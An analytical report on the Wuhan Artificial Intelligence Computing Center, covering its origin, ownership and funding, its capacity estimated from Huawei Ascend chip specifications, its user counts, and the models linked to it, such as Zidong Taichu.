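# The Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center

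## Origin, ownership and public funding in the official record

The Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center (武汉人工智能计算中心) is a city-backed data center in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. It opened on May 31, 2021 in the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, a state-run technology district also known as Optics Valley of China. Companies, universities and research institutes train and run AI models on its machines, which use Huawei's Ascend chips and MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models. The center started with a capacity of 100 petaflops and has since expanded. Huawei has built similar centers with other Chinese cities.

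Most public information about the center's origin comes from parties with a stake in it. The fullest English accounts are on the regional pages of China Daily, a state newspaper, and are credited to chinaopticsvalley.com, the zone's own site. Huawei's accounts are marketing. The main outside study is *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and Chou, three analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its footnotes on the center lead mostly back to Chinese newspapers and government notices. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

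### What an AI computing center does

An AI computing center (智算中心) is a data center built mainly to train and run AI models. Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers repeatedly and adjusting the model a little after each round. General-purpose processors do this slowly, so an AI computing center links many specialized chips that do thousands of the multiplications at once and can share one job. Users book time on the chips, as they would with any cloud service. Chinese policy treats AI computing as a separate category. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), calls for more supercomputing and more "intelligent compute", meaning capacity optimized for AI.

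A computing center's size is usually measured in petaflops. One petaflops is one thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and Chinese sources write 100 petaflops as 100P. For AI centers, the figure is normally the chips' theoretical peak speed when working with 16-bit numbers, a fairly coarse format that suits AI work. The English pages of China Daily often mistranslate the unit of the center's capacity as "petahash per second", but hashes are a unit from cryptocurrency mining.

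The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives a rule of thumb for what AI computing centers of different sizes can do in its late 2025 report on their uses, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. Training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips with a capacity in exaflops (thousands of petaflops). A center in the hundreds of petaflops is enough to train or adapt models with about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, or to run finished ones. By that standard, the Wuhan center belongs in the second group.

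Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips. The Wuhan center opened with the Ascend 910, a training chip that Huawei launched in 2019. MindSpore, which Huawei released as open-source software in 2020, turns a programmer's description of a model into instructions for the chips, as PyTorch does for most AI developers elsewhere. Most AI code assumes PyTorch and chips from the American company Nvidia, so developers who move to Ascend usually have to adapt their code, and Huawei needs a body of users who have already done so.

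### Why Chinese chips

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies on it. A year later the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment. From September 2020 this cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the Ascend 910, and Huawei had to rely on stockpiles and, later, Chinese factories.

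At this stage, the restrictions affected Huawei as a chipmaker but did not yet limit what Wuhan could buy. When the city planned its center, it could still have ordered Nvidia's A100, then the leading chip for AI training, because the United States did not restrict exports of the A100 to China until 2022. In choosing Huawei's Ascend chips in 2020 and 2021, the city was probably protecting itself against a future American ban, while Huawei needed customers at home because it had lost markets abroad. This is an inference from the timing. The announcements about the center are mostly about local industry and hardly mention US policy.

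Some public contracts have since made the preference for domestic equipment explicit. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a state telecom company's project in Guangdong province excluded imported equipment and specified a newer Ascend chip.

### From pilot zone to opening

The center grew out of a national program. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology announced that it would set up about 20 "AI innovative development pilot zones" by 2023. Applicant cities had to show strong universities, an industrial base, adequate infrastructure and clear support measures, according to Xinhua's *China to build 20 new AI innovative development pilot zones* (2019). The ministry approved Wuhan's zone on September 4, 2020, according to China Daily's *Wuhan to develop AI innovation pilot zone* (2020).

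Construction of the computing center began in January 2021 and operation in May, according to China Daily's *Wuhan AI Computing Center leads China's computing development* (2021), which ranks Wuhan ahead of 13 national pilot zones for speed. *Huawei’s AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation*, from the technology outlet Synced, gives the exact opening date as May 31. China Daily's *Phase-two of Wuhan AI center begins operation* (2022) instead puts the opening "one year later" than the September 2020 approval, which would mean September 2021. This looks like loose writing, because the newspaper's own article of September 28, 2021 describes a center that had been running since May, and Hannas and colleagues also give May.

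Huawei advertises that the center took 120 days to complete, half the usual time. The claim fits the other dates, since 120 days before May 31 is January 31. Huawei's *Wuhan AI Computing Center* credits the speed to the company's modular data center system, in which a factory builds the rooms as finished units and a crew assembles them on site.

### The platform plan of May 2021

Ten days before the opening, a Hubei news outlet reported that the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (one of China's main state AI laboratories), Huawei and the East Lake zone planned to build a shared Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. Drawing on that report, Hannas and colleagues write that the partners wanted an "ecology" covering the whole chain from perception through cognition to decision, as a basis for "autonomously controllable" general AI. The immediate purpose was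 to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce.

In Chinese technology policy, "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) usually means that China controls the technology and does not depend on foreign suppliers, though English readers may take it as a statement about AI safety. If it has its usual meaning here, the phrase is the closest thing in the center's early record to a stated motive for using Huawei's chips.

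Each partner's role in the plan followed from what it had. The Institute of Automation brought researchers and models, including Zidong Taichu, a model family for text, images and sound. Huawei had the chips and software, and the zone had the site and the local companies. In December 2021 a new institute, Wuhan AI Research, opened in the zone under the Institute of Automation's lead, with a planned staff of 200. Hannas and colleagues go much further and treat the plan as the start of a national attempt to reach artificial general intelligence by embedding AI in a whole city. Much of their evidence for that concerns a different body, which Peking University set up in the zone in November 2022 to build a large "social simulator", so it does little to explain why the city wanted a computing center in early 2021.

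Liu Junyi of Huawei's Hubei office told China Daily that the company would use the center as the base for an innovation center and develop applications there for manufacturing, city management, power-line inspection and quality checks on cotton textiles. The center therefore also gave Huawei a way to get local firms working with Ascend.

### The supercomputer next door

The Wuhan Supercomputing Center (武汉超算中心) stands next to the AI center. The two are easy to confuse because officials call them "twinned" centers, they issue joint announcements, and Huawei equipped both. The AI center serves companies and researchers who train or run AI models, while the Supercomputing Center, according to Hannas and colleagues, mainly computes for fields such as aerospace, genome sequencing and national defense. Such work often needs 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise but slower to process than those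 typically used in AI, so adding the two centers' petaflops could be misleading without checking how each was counted.

The Supercomputing Center opened on November 23, 2022 with 54 of a planned 200 petaflops, according to Huawei's *Wuhan Supercomputing Center* (2026). Huawei says it was completed in 172 days and calls this "Wuhan speed". But the local government had announced the start of its construction on the day the AI center opened, as Synced reported, almost eighteen months before the supercomputer went into service. Huawei's count starts only in early June 2022, about two weeks before the first prefabricated unit was installed. Its figure of 120 days for the AI center is more credible, but both figures cover only the phase in which Huawei's product does best and leave out planning, approvals and any earlier site preparation.

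### Who owns it, and what it cost

According to China Daily, the Wuhan government initiated the center and the zone undertook it. Synced's headline calls it "Huawei's" center, which fairly describes the technology but is misleading about ownership.

"Undertook" leaves a lot open, however. It could mean that the zone paid for the center, managed its construction, or took responsibility for running it. Chinese districts commonly handle such projects through a state-owned investment company, which borrows the money, signs the contracts and holds the assets. Neither China Daily nor Huawei names such a company for the Wuhan center, and neither identifies its operator or general contractor. The known roles come down to this:

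| Role | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Initiator | Wuhan city government |
| Responsible body | East Lake High-tech Development Zone |
| Supplier of chips, software and modular building system | Huawei |
| Legal owner and investing company | Not established |
| Operating company | Not established |
| Total cost and Huawei's contract value | Not established |

No tender notice, investment total or contract price has been found for the Wuhan center. This is a little surprising, because investment figures are public for comparable projects. The city of Xuchang, in neighboring Henan province, announced a planned investment of 1.5 billion yuan (about $232 million) when it signed with Huawei in early 2021 (Liao, 2021, *Huawei to Help Build AI Center in China's Henan Province*). Tianjin's center, a project of Huawei and one of the city's districts, had a budget of up to 1.27 billion yuan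 for a planned 300 petaflops (Li, *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center*).

Tianjin's figures work out to roughly 4.2 million yuan per petaflops. At that rate, Wuhan's first 100 petaflops would have cost a little over 400 million yuan. I would not rely on this estimate because Tianjin's total is an upper limit, it covers 41 modular rooms as well as the chips, and the price of computing equipment changes quickly.

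Even inside the East Lake zone, disclosure varies by project. Yicai Global's *Hubei Radio TV soars after joining USD345 million AI computing project* names the main investor, the operator and the cost (2.5 billion yuan) of another AI computing center there. A subsidiary of a listed broadcaster was funding that center, and listed companies have to tell their shareholders about large investments. A district government's company has no public shareholders to inform, though it may disclose something to lenders if it issues bonds.

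### Public money for users

Building the center is one public expense. Helping people to use it is another, and the record on that side is somewhat better.

In August 2023, the two neighboring centers jointly launched a large-model incentive plan for local companies, universities and research institutes, guided by the city's science and technology bureau and a bureau of the zone. According to China Daily's *Wuhan issues large AI model incentive plan* (2023), participants would get computing time on Ascend 910 and Nvidia A100 chips, help from engineers, staff training, support with research papers and project applications, and recommendations for hiring. The announcement does not state the monetary value of this support or set a quota of computing hours.

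By then, American rules had barred the sale of Nvidia A100s to China for most of a year, so the chips probably came from earlier purchases. The plan covers both centers, so its mention of Nvidia hardware is not evidence that the AI center itself had any. It does suggest that the organizers thought Ascend chips alone would not be enough to attract model developers in 2023.

City policy has since moved toward "compute vouchers" (算力券), through which the government pays part of a user's computing bill. The Wuhan Municipal Government's digital economy plan for 2025 to 2027, *武汉市加快推进数字经济高质量发展实施方案* (2025), promises more voucher support but gives no amount. The same item sets targets of 70% average utilization for the city's data centers and 7.2 exaflops of high-performance capacity by 2027. It does not name the AI Computing Center.

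In June 2026, Wang Shuo, who heads the city's data bureau, said that a new version of the voucher policy, worth 100 million yuan, would come out soon, according to Yicai's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”，让算力像水电一样用得起* (2026). It would be open to universities, research institutes, companies and individual founders in the city's communities for one-person businesses. By then Wuhan had eight AI computing centers, so the original one can expect only part of that money. In September the provincial government also promised vouchers, with a higher subsidy rate and coverage extended to paid access to finished models, according to Yicai's *湖北：发放“算力券”提升补贴比例* (2026). It is unclear whether Wuhan has issued its own new vouchers.

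Vouchers also make a center's accounts harder to interpret. Users receive the subsidy, but the money ends up with whoever sells the computing time. If the seller is publicly owned, the government has paid for both the machines and some of the demand, and a full order book doesn't prove that users would pay the unsubsidized price.

### Dates, intentions and value for money

The official announcements are decent evidence for when the center opened, who sponsored it and what the sponsors hoped for, but not for whether it was worth the money. Their argument that it was relies on a multiplier. China Daily's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) cites unnamed experts who estimate that each yuan invested in computing power generates 3 to 4 yuan of GDP. The bigger problem is that this general ratio doesn't account for how much a particular center is used, and applying it here would require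 the missing investment figure.

Judging the center properly would require at least its cost, the share of available hours that users filled, and the prices they paid. These figures matter because CAICT found in its 2025 report that utilization differs widely between China's AI computing centers, and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular still needed to become more useful. The finding applies to these centers as a group, and Wuhan's may be one of the better ones.

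## Capacity and expansions checked against hardware specifications

More is publicly known about the center's capacity than about its cost. The center opened with 100 petaflops in May 2021, doubled to 200 in February 2022 and had 400 by September 2024. These figures come from official announcements and local news, without a published number of chips. That number can be estimated from Huawei's hardware specifications, and a 2023 paper about a model trained on almost the same amount of hardware indicates what such a machine can do in practice.

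### From 100 to 400 petaflops

The center first doubled its capacity with its second phase, completed on February 7, 2022, according to China Daily. The newspaper had reported the previous September that demand already exceeded 200 petaflops, which may explain why the expansion came only eight months after the opening.

A comparison in one China Daily article confirms that the newspaper's "petahash" figures are really petaflops. The article equates the enlarged center with more than 100,000 computers, which works out to about 2 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per computer if the center's capacity is read in petaflops. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) uses the same conversion, equating 10,000 petaflops with five million notebooks.

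The second doubling is harder to date. Hannas and colleagues write that the center expanded to 400 petaflops in September 2024, but this is probably the date of their source rather than of the expansion. They cite a Hubei provincial government page of September 23, 2024, whose title is about the province's rank in computing power. They also cite that page for the 1,500-petaflop capacity of China Mobile's AI computing center in Wuhan. That center already had this capacity when it opened on January 8, 2024, according to China Daily's *China Mobile to set up largest smart computing center in C China* (2024). At least one figure on the government page was therefore more than eight months old, and the 400 petaflops could be as old or older. The AI center's expansion to 400 petaflops can be dated only to the period between February 2022 and September 2024.

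The center's latest known capacity is 400 petaflops, which may no longer be current. The city and provincial totals for 2025 and 2026 do not list the center separately.

### The chips behind the figures

Huawei rates the Ascend 910 at 256 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, with a maximum power draw of 310 watts. The chip has 32 cores, and each can multiply two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers per clock cycle, which takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. At about a billion cycles per second, 32 cores come to roughly 260 teraflops. This is a ceiling because it assumes that every core has numbers to multiply in every cycle. In real training, cores often wait for data from memory or from other chips.

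Huawei sells the chip on cards, in servers and in complete clusters. Its Atlas 300T training card delivers up to 280 teraflops, and its training servers hold eight chips each. The Atlas 900, which Huawei introduced in September 2019, joins many such servers into a cluster of 256 to 1,024 petaflops, or about 1,000 to 4,000 chips. Chips exchange data over Huawei's own links within a server and over 100-gigabit Ethernet between servers. Huawei promoted the Atlas 900 with a record time of 59.8 seconds for training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model. The Wuhan center opened with 100 petaflops, less than half the capacity of the smallest Atlas 900 cluster.

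Dividing the center's announced capacity by the speed of one chip gives these estimates:

| Date | Announced capacity | Chips at 256 teraflops | Chips at 280 teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 100P | about 390 | about 360 |
| February 2022 | 200P | about 780 | about 710 |
| By September 2024 | 400P | about 1,560 | about 1,430 |

The first two rows are fairly reliable because the Ascend 910 was Huawei's only large training chip at the time. The third is right only if the last 200 petaflops came from the same generation of chips. If the center bought newer, faster Ascend chips, it needed fewer. In an extreme case, with chips as fast as those in Huawei's 2025 machines (about 780 teraflops each), the last expansion would have taken only about 260 chips, bringing the center's total to a little over 1,000.

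Another uncertainty is that the announcements do not specify the numerical precision of their capacity figures. These estimates assume 16 bits, the usual practice in China. The Ascend 910 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a center that counted its capacity at 8 bits would need half as many chips to reach the same figure.

### A training run on 393 petaflops

Peak performance is a poor guide to how long a job will take. The best available guide is the training of CodeGeeX, a model that writes computer code. A team from Tsinghua University, the AI company Zhipu and Huawei trained it between April and June 2022. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training used 1,536 Ascend 910 chips and Huawei's MindSpore software. At 256 teraflops per chip, this comes to 393 petaflops, almost exactly the Wuhan center's latest known capacity.

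CodeGeeX is not known to have been trained at the Wuhan center. Two months before training began, the center's announced capacity was 200 petaflops, about half of what the team used, so the team trained the model elsewhere unless the center expanded very quickly without announcing it.

The model has 13 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 850 billion tokens (short pieces of text or code). Each chip has 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model of this size and the extra data that training requires. The team split each copy of the model across eight chips and ran 192 copies side by side. At each step, the copies processed different examples and then combined their adjustments. The chips must communicate constantly, and a delay anywhere can leave other chips idle.

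A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic involved. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The total is therefore 6 × parameters × tokens:

6 × 13 billion × 850 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10²² operations

At its peak of 393 petaflops, the cluster would have finished the run in just under two days. The run took two months, so the cluster averaged about 3% of its peak performance.

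The daily rates that Zheng and colleagues report help explain the gap. The cluster initially processed 24.2 billion tokens a day. The team then merged several small operations into larger ones, so the chips spent less time moving intermediate results, and used an automatic tool to choose the fastest version of each operation. These changes raised the rate to 54.3 billion.

| Stage | Tokens per day | Useful petaflops | Share of peak |
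|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 24.2 billion | 22 | about 6% |
| After optimization | 54.3 billion | 49 | about 12% |
| Average over two months | about 14 billion | about 13 | about 3% |

Even at the slower rate, 850 billion tokens should have taken only 35 days, so the cluster must have spent almost four weeks of the two months on something other than steady training. Zheng and colleagues mention many engineering problems, which they attribute to Ascend and MindSpore being fairly new. Crashes, restarts and debugging therefore probably account for much of the lost time.

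The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. Its 213,000 training steps, at the larger of its two batch sizes, would come to 1.34 trillion tokens, which is more than the total it gives, perhaps because part of each batch was padding. Using the higher figure would raise the two-month average to about 5% of peak, which is still low. Google reported about 46% for PaLM, a much larger language model that it trained on its own chips and described in the same year.

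These results suggest that, at the optimized rate and with every chip assigned to the job, the original 100 petaflops would have needed about two months to train a model like CodeGeeX, and 400 petaflops about 15 days. Both estimates leave out interruptions and assume a single user, but the center is shared and had more than 40 institutions and companies as users in its first few months. The estimates are consistent with CAICT's rule of thumb that a center of this size suits models with around ten billion parameters. Huawei's software has had more than four years to improve since the CodeGeeX run, so 12% is probably too low for a well-prepared job today, but no comparable measurement from the Wuhan center is available.

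### The building and its electricity

The chip estimate also makes Huawei's claim of a 120-day build easier to believe. At eight chips per server, 100 petaflops requires only about 50 servers. A crew could plausibly install those and the prefabricated rooms to house them in that time. Most of the work would have been on the power supply, cooling and building, where factory-made modules save the most time.

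Huawei also advertises a power usage effectiveness (PUE) as low as 1.25. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so at 1.25 every 100 kilowatt-hours for computing require another 25 for cooling, power conversion and lighting. This is good but not extraordinary for a new building, since in 2021 MIIT set a target of below 1.3 for new large Chinese data centers by the end of 2023. "As low as" suggests that 1.25 is a best case. PUE usually rises in hot weather, when cooling takes more power, and Wuhan's summers are very hot. It can also rise when many machines are idle, because some cooling and power equipment keeps running. A full-year average would be more informative, but Huawei's claim does not include one.

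A PUE of 1.25 instead of 1.5 saves a modest amount of electricity. About 1,560 Ascend 910 chips at 310 watts each would draw close to half a megawatt. If the other parts of the servers and the network double that, the computers use about 1 megawatt and the whole site about 1.25. With a PUE of 1.5, the site would need 1.5 megawatts. The difference is about 2 million kilowatt-hours a year if the machines run at full power all the time. This matters for the center's operating budget, but underusing the chips would probably waste much more money, given what they cost.

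### Its size by 2026 standards

The center was no longer large even by local standards in 2024, when China Mobile opened its center in the same zone with almost four times the capacity. China Mobile planned to reach 6,800 petaflops by the end of that year but apparently did not do so on schedule. In August 2025, Liu and Lu (2025) reported in Hubei Daily that all of Wuhan had a little over 5,000 petaflops of high-performance computing, and that the province's largest computing cluster was in another city, Yichang, with 3,500. Definitions of "high-performance" and "cluster" may vary, but the mismatch is a good reason to distinguish announced plans from installed capacity.

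A similar problem affects Hannas and colleagues' projection that Wuhan's computing centers would reach 30 exaflops (30,000 petaflops) in 2025, about six times the city's reported capacity that August. The headline of the newspaper article they cite is about Hubei as a whole, so they may have applied a provincial projection to the city.

By June 2026, Wuhan had nearly 6,000 petaflops of high-performance computing, according to Yicai. If the AI center still had 400 petaflops, it supplied about 7% of the total. The city was working on 15 large computing projects and wanted 15,000 petaflops of usable capacity by the end of the year, more than twice its earlier goal of 7,200 for 2027.

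Liu and Lu put Hubei's total computing capacity at more than 15,000 petaflops in August 2025. The center's 400 petaflops would be a little under 3% of that. The comparison is only approximate because, although more than 70% of the provincial total was AI computing, the rest included general-purpose and scientific machines. In September 2026, China News Service's *湖北省算力产业生态大会举行 发布词元交易中心* (2026) put the province at about 20,000 petaflops in 43 computing centers. A month later, Hubei Daily's *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”* (2026) gave a more cautious "above 18,000". On either figure, the center's share had fallen to about 2%.

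Beijing is much further ahead. Its public AI computing platform passed 10,000 petaflops in March 2025, and the Wuhan center has about 4% of that capacity. Beijing added 38,000 petaflops of AI computing in 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). That is a little over 100 petaflops a day, as much as the Wuhan center had when it opened.

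Analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents to compare data centers. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 1 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the center's 400 petaflops equal about 400 H100s on paper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 200 times as many. In practice, the Wuhan center may match only about 120 H100s, if its chips deliver 12% of their peak, as in the optimized CodeGeeX run, and H100s deliver 40%, a plausible rate for a well-run job.

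Huawei's newer machines have changed the scale most. The company now links hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips closely enough to work as one computer, which it calls a supernode. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, it showed the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a supernode with 384 chips and a speed of 300 petaflops, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). The Wuhan center probably opened with almost the same number of chips and a third of the speed. In September 2025, Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) announced that the company's cloud supernodes would grow from 384 chips to 8,192. Almost every major Chinese computing vendor displayed supernodes at the same annual Shanghai conference in July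 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), and one of them, Sugon, showed a cluster with 100,000 chips.

Such machines also make the 2024 figure a less reliable guide to the center's current capacity. Two 384-chip supernodes would raise it from 400 petaflops to 1,000. Installing them might require more power and cooling but no new building, so the center could have grown considerably since 2024 without the kind of construction that local newspapers usually cover.

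## Users and models in operator reports and published papers

Since 2021 the center and local newspapers have reported growing numbers of users, partners and "solutions". These counts are decent evidence that many organizations have dealt with the center, but they do not measure how many hours its chips run. The evidence about models is also limited. Developers probably trained Zidong Taichu, the best-known model linked to the center, partly on its machines, but the most closely related technical paper describes a much smaller model trained on four Nvidia chips.

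### What the official figures count

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | More than 40 | Research institutes and companies "attracted" | China Daily |
| February 2022 | More than 100 | "Major firms" served, besides universities | China Daily |
| December 2022 | More than 80 | "Industrial consortium partners" | Hannas and colleagues |
| March 2023 | 270 | "Users" | Hannas and colleagues |
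| July 2023 | 184 | "AI innovation solutions" | China Daily |
| September 2024 | 300 | Companies served | Hannas and colleagues |
| September 2024 | More than 200 | "Scenario-based solutions" | Hannas and colleagues |

These numbers don't reliably show growth because they seem to count different things. The 80 partners reported in December 2022 are fewer than the 100 firms reported ten months earlier, which makes sense only if "partner" is a narrower category than "customer". The 270 users may include universities or individual accounts, so the 300 companies reported eighteen months later could be a large increase or hardly any.

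"Solution" is an even looser term, usually meaning a software package for a particular job, such as spotting defects on a production line. One company can have several, and a package may exist without anyone paying for it. In December 2022 the center planned to develop about 100, and seven months later it reported 184. Either it far exceeded its plan or the definition became broader. Fourteen months after that, the reported total was "more than 200", so apparently only a few had been added, though that figure may be old or rounded.

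Some figures reflect planned cooperation. In February 2022, China Daily mentioned over 200 corporations "willing to cooperate". China Daily's *Conference on computing, big data held in Wuhan* (2023) reports that the AI center and the neighboring Supercomputing Center signed cooperation agreements with 23 institutes that August, but gives no separate figures for each center.

In September 2021, China Daily reported "actual computing power demand" of more than 200 petaflops, when the center's capacity was 100. The center could not have supplied that much, so the figure must refer to requests or to users' estimates of their needs. Users may not have needed all of it at the same time. The figure is reasonable evidence of interest during the center's first months, but not of how much computing users bought.

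A count of 300 companies could describe a nearly idle center or a fully used one, so a better measure of use would be chip-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour. If the center has about 1,560 chips, the estimate for 400 petaflops of Ascend 910s, it can offer 13.7 million chip-hours a year. If each of 300 companies rented an eight-chip server for four weeks, together they would use 1.6 million chip-hours, or 12% of the total. A single laboratory training a large model all year could use nearly all 13.7 million.

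The center's utilization rate and prices are not publicly known, nor is any user count from 2025 or 2026. Some centers in other cities have idle capacity, so Wuhan's may not be busy.

### Four users

Douyu, a game-streaming company based in the East Lake zone, is among the earliest named users. In February 2022 it reported a large increase in research efficiency, shorter training times and better image quality, according to China Daily. The reported improvement in image quality suggests it was training models to enhance video. Douyu gave no figures, and it is unclear what hardware it had used before.

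Wuhan Handleray Technology is a more informative case because it is a small company that has bought computing time. It began buying in 2022, and a manager told China Daily the following year that the company had spent less on computing, trained models faster and delivered products sooner. One would expect these gains if Handleray had previously relied on a few machines in its office. They do not show that the center was cheaper or faster than a commercial cloud service, which is the comparison that matters for a public investment.

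Engineers at Wuhan Yangtze Computing Technology develop manufacturing algorithms at the center and install the finished models in the company's own server factory, its product director, Luo Sihan, told China Daily in 2021. Training a model takes many chips for a short time, while running it on a production line takes a few chips all day, so it makes sense to rent chips for training and own the ones used in production. But Luo reported no change in defects, labor or output. The company also makes computing equipment, so its experience may not apply to an ordinary factory.

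According to Hannas and colleagues, the research arm of the gene-sequencing group BGI uses the AI center and the neighboring Supercomputing Center for "spatiotemporal omics", the study of which genes are active in each part of a tissue and how the pattern changes over time. They do not say how much of this work each center does, but the AI center's share may be small because genome sequencing is a specialty of the Supercomputing Center.

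All four uses are plausible, but the accounts include no measurements, such as the time or cost of training the same model before and after the move. The accounts of Douyu, Handleray and Yangtze Computing also come from articles promoting the center, which are unlikely to include dissatisfied customers.

### How Zidong Taichu combines text, images and sound

The Institute of Automation launched Zidong Taichu, a multimodal model (one that handles several kinds of data), at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on July 9, 2021. Huanqiu's *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手* (2021) describes a demonstration in which a virtual character built on the model answered questions about a video and composed a poem.

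The clearest technical account of such a design from the same research group is *OPT* (2021), short for Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer. Its model works in three stages:

1. Separate encoders turn text, images and audio into lists of numbers. Each list represents a small piece of the input, such as a word or part of a picture.
2. A cross-modal encoder processes all the pieces together, so that the word "dog", a picture of a dog and the spoken word can influence one another.
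3. Two decoders turn the combined result back into text or an image.

The model learns these connections from 641,716 matched triplets of image, text and audio from Open Images, a public image collection. In some exercises, the researchers hide a word, an image region or a stretch of audio, and the model has to predict it from what remains. In others, they hide a whole modality, such as the text, and the model has to use only the remaining ones. The model also learns to judge whether a picture, a text and a recording belong together. The researchers report promising results on tasks that involve understanding or generating content across modalities.

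Good evidence suggests that OPT and Zidong Taichu are related. The researchers posted the paper eight days before the launch, and its co-authors include Wang Jinqiao, who later led Zidong Taichu's development. China Daily also calls Zidong Taichu "the world's first omni-perception pre-trainer", using the name in the paper's title.

OPT and Zidong Taichu are not the same trained model, however. The researchers trained OPT on four Nvidia V100 chips, whereas Xu Bo, the institute's director, said at the launch that Zidong Taichu's computing power, models and software framework were all developed in China. The models also differ in size. The institute advertises Zidong Taichu as having 100 billion parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Four V100s have at most 128 gigabytes of memory in total, and training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone. The paper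 is useful for understanding the method, but its hardware, data and results cannot be taken as those of the full Zidong Taichu.

### Four versions, and where the training took place

The developers have released four main versions:

| Version | Public launch | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2021 | Text, images and speech in one model |
| 2.0 | 2023 | Video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds added |
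| 3.0 | Late 2024 | Upgrade with a claimed 100 billion parameters |
| 4.0 | Autumn 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning about images, video and sound |

Zidong Taichu's upgrade from version 1.0 to 2.0 included 3D point clouds, which are sets of measured positions that trace the shape of an object or a street, according to MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*. Version 3.0 appeared at a forum hosted by the province's science department and the East Lake zone, according to China Services Info's *Zidong Taichu multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC*. Liu (2025), in *国产大模型紫东太初4.0发布!*, quotes Wang as saying that version 4.0 can find particular passages in a 180-minute video and operate an app to book a hospital appointment. Wang is describing features rather than reporting test results, and he has a commercial interest in the model. He heads Wuhan AI Research, which co-develops it, and chairs a company that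 commercializes it, according to Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026).

*From Perception to Cognition*, on Huawei's MindSpore software site, describes the center's role most directly. It credits the institute's algorithms, the Ascend platform and "the computing power of the Wuhan AI Computing Center" with supporting Zidong Taichu. China Daily also writes that the institute launched the model "relying on the center". But it names Wuhan AI Research as a partner in the launch, and that organization opened five months after version 1.0 came out. The newspaper seems to have combined several years of work into one event, so its account is poor evidence of which version used the center.

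The dates make it unlikely that the developers trained a full 100-billion-parameter version 1.0 from scratch at the center. Only 39 days separate the center's opening from the model's launch. At 12% of peak performance, the rate of the optimized CodeGeeX run, 100 petaflops would deliver about 4 × 10²² operations in that time. By the same rule of thumb as for CodeGeeX, that would be enough for:

4 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 67 billion tokens

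OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens a year earlier. The Wuhan total also depends on the assumptions that nobody else used the center and that its software worked well from the first day. The developers may have done much of the training elsewhere, combined models they had trained earlier, or used a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A smaller version would have been much easier to train. In May 2023 the developers opened a text, image and speech model that MindSpore labels "3.8B", presumably 3.8 billion parameters. The center could have trained a model of that size within weeks.

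Later versions of Zidong Taichu had more time and more chips available, so it is more plausible that they were trained at the center. Hannas and colleagues write that the center "hosts" the model, but this may mean only that users can run the finished model there, which takes far less computing than training it.

Wuhan University and Huawei developed LuoJiaNet, software for interpreting satellite and aerial images, and paired it with an image library called LuoJiaSET. These images can be too large to process in one piece, and many record infrared and other light that people cannot see. Programs that work well on ordinary photographs therefore often need changes before they can tell crops from grassland or find new buildings. Hannas and colleagues report that the center hosts LuoJiaNet, and they cite a July 2022 university announcement for the project. They do not report how many chips it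 used, how long training took or how accurate it is, so readers need other evidence to judge its technical performance.

The links between models and the center therefore differ in strength:

| Model | Link to the center | Evidence of training there |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Related to Zidong Taichu | None; trained on Nvidia chips |
| Zidong Taichu | Developers and local media credit its computing power | Probable for some versions, without technical details |
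| LuoJiaNet | Reported as hosted there | Not established |
| Yangtze Computing's factory models | Company says it develops them there | Company's statement only |

Oddly, the plainest statement about model development at the center concerns the unnamed factory models of a local server maker.

### What it costs to leave Nvidia's software

Most of these users would have had to adapt their programs. An AI program runs on a chip through several layers of software. A framework such as PyTorch or MindSpore sits above libraries of ready-made operations, tools for moving data between chips, and a driver that controls the hardware. Nvidia calls its version of these lower layers CUDA, and Huawei calls its version CANN.

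A company moving to Ascend can rewrite its model in MindSpore, or keep PyTorch and use an adapter that passes each operation to CANN. The adapter avoids the rewrite but works well only if CANN has a fast and correct counterpart for every operation the model uses. A model may fail on one unusual operation even if its hundreds of common ones work.

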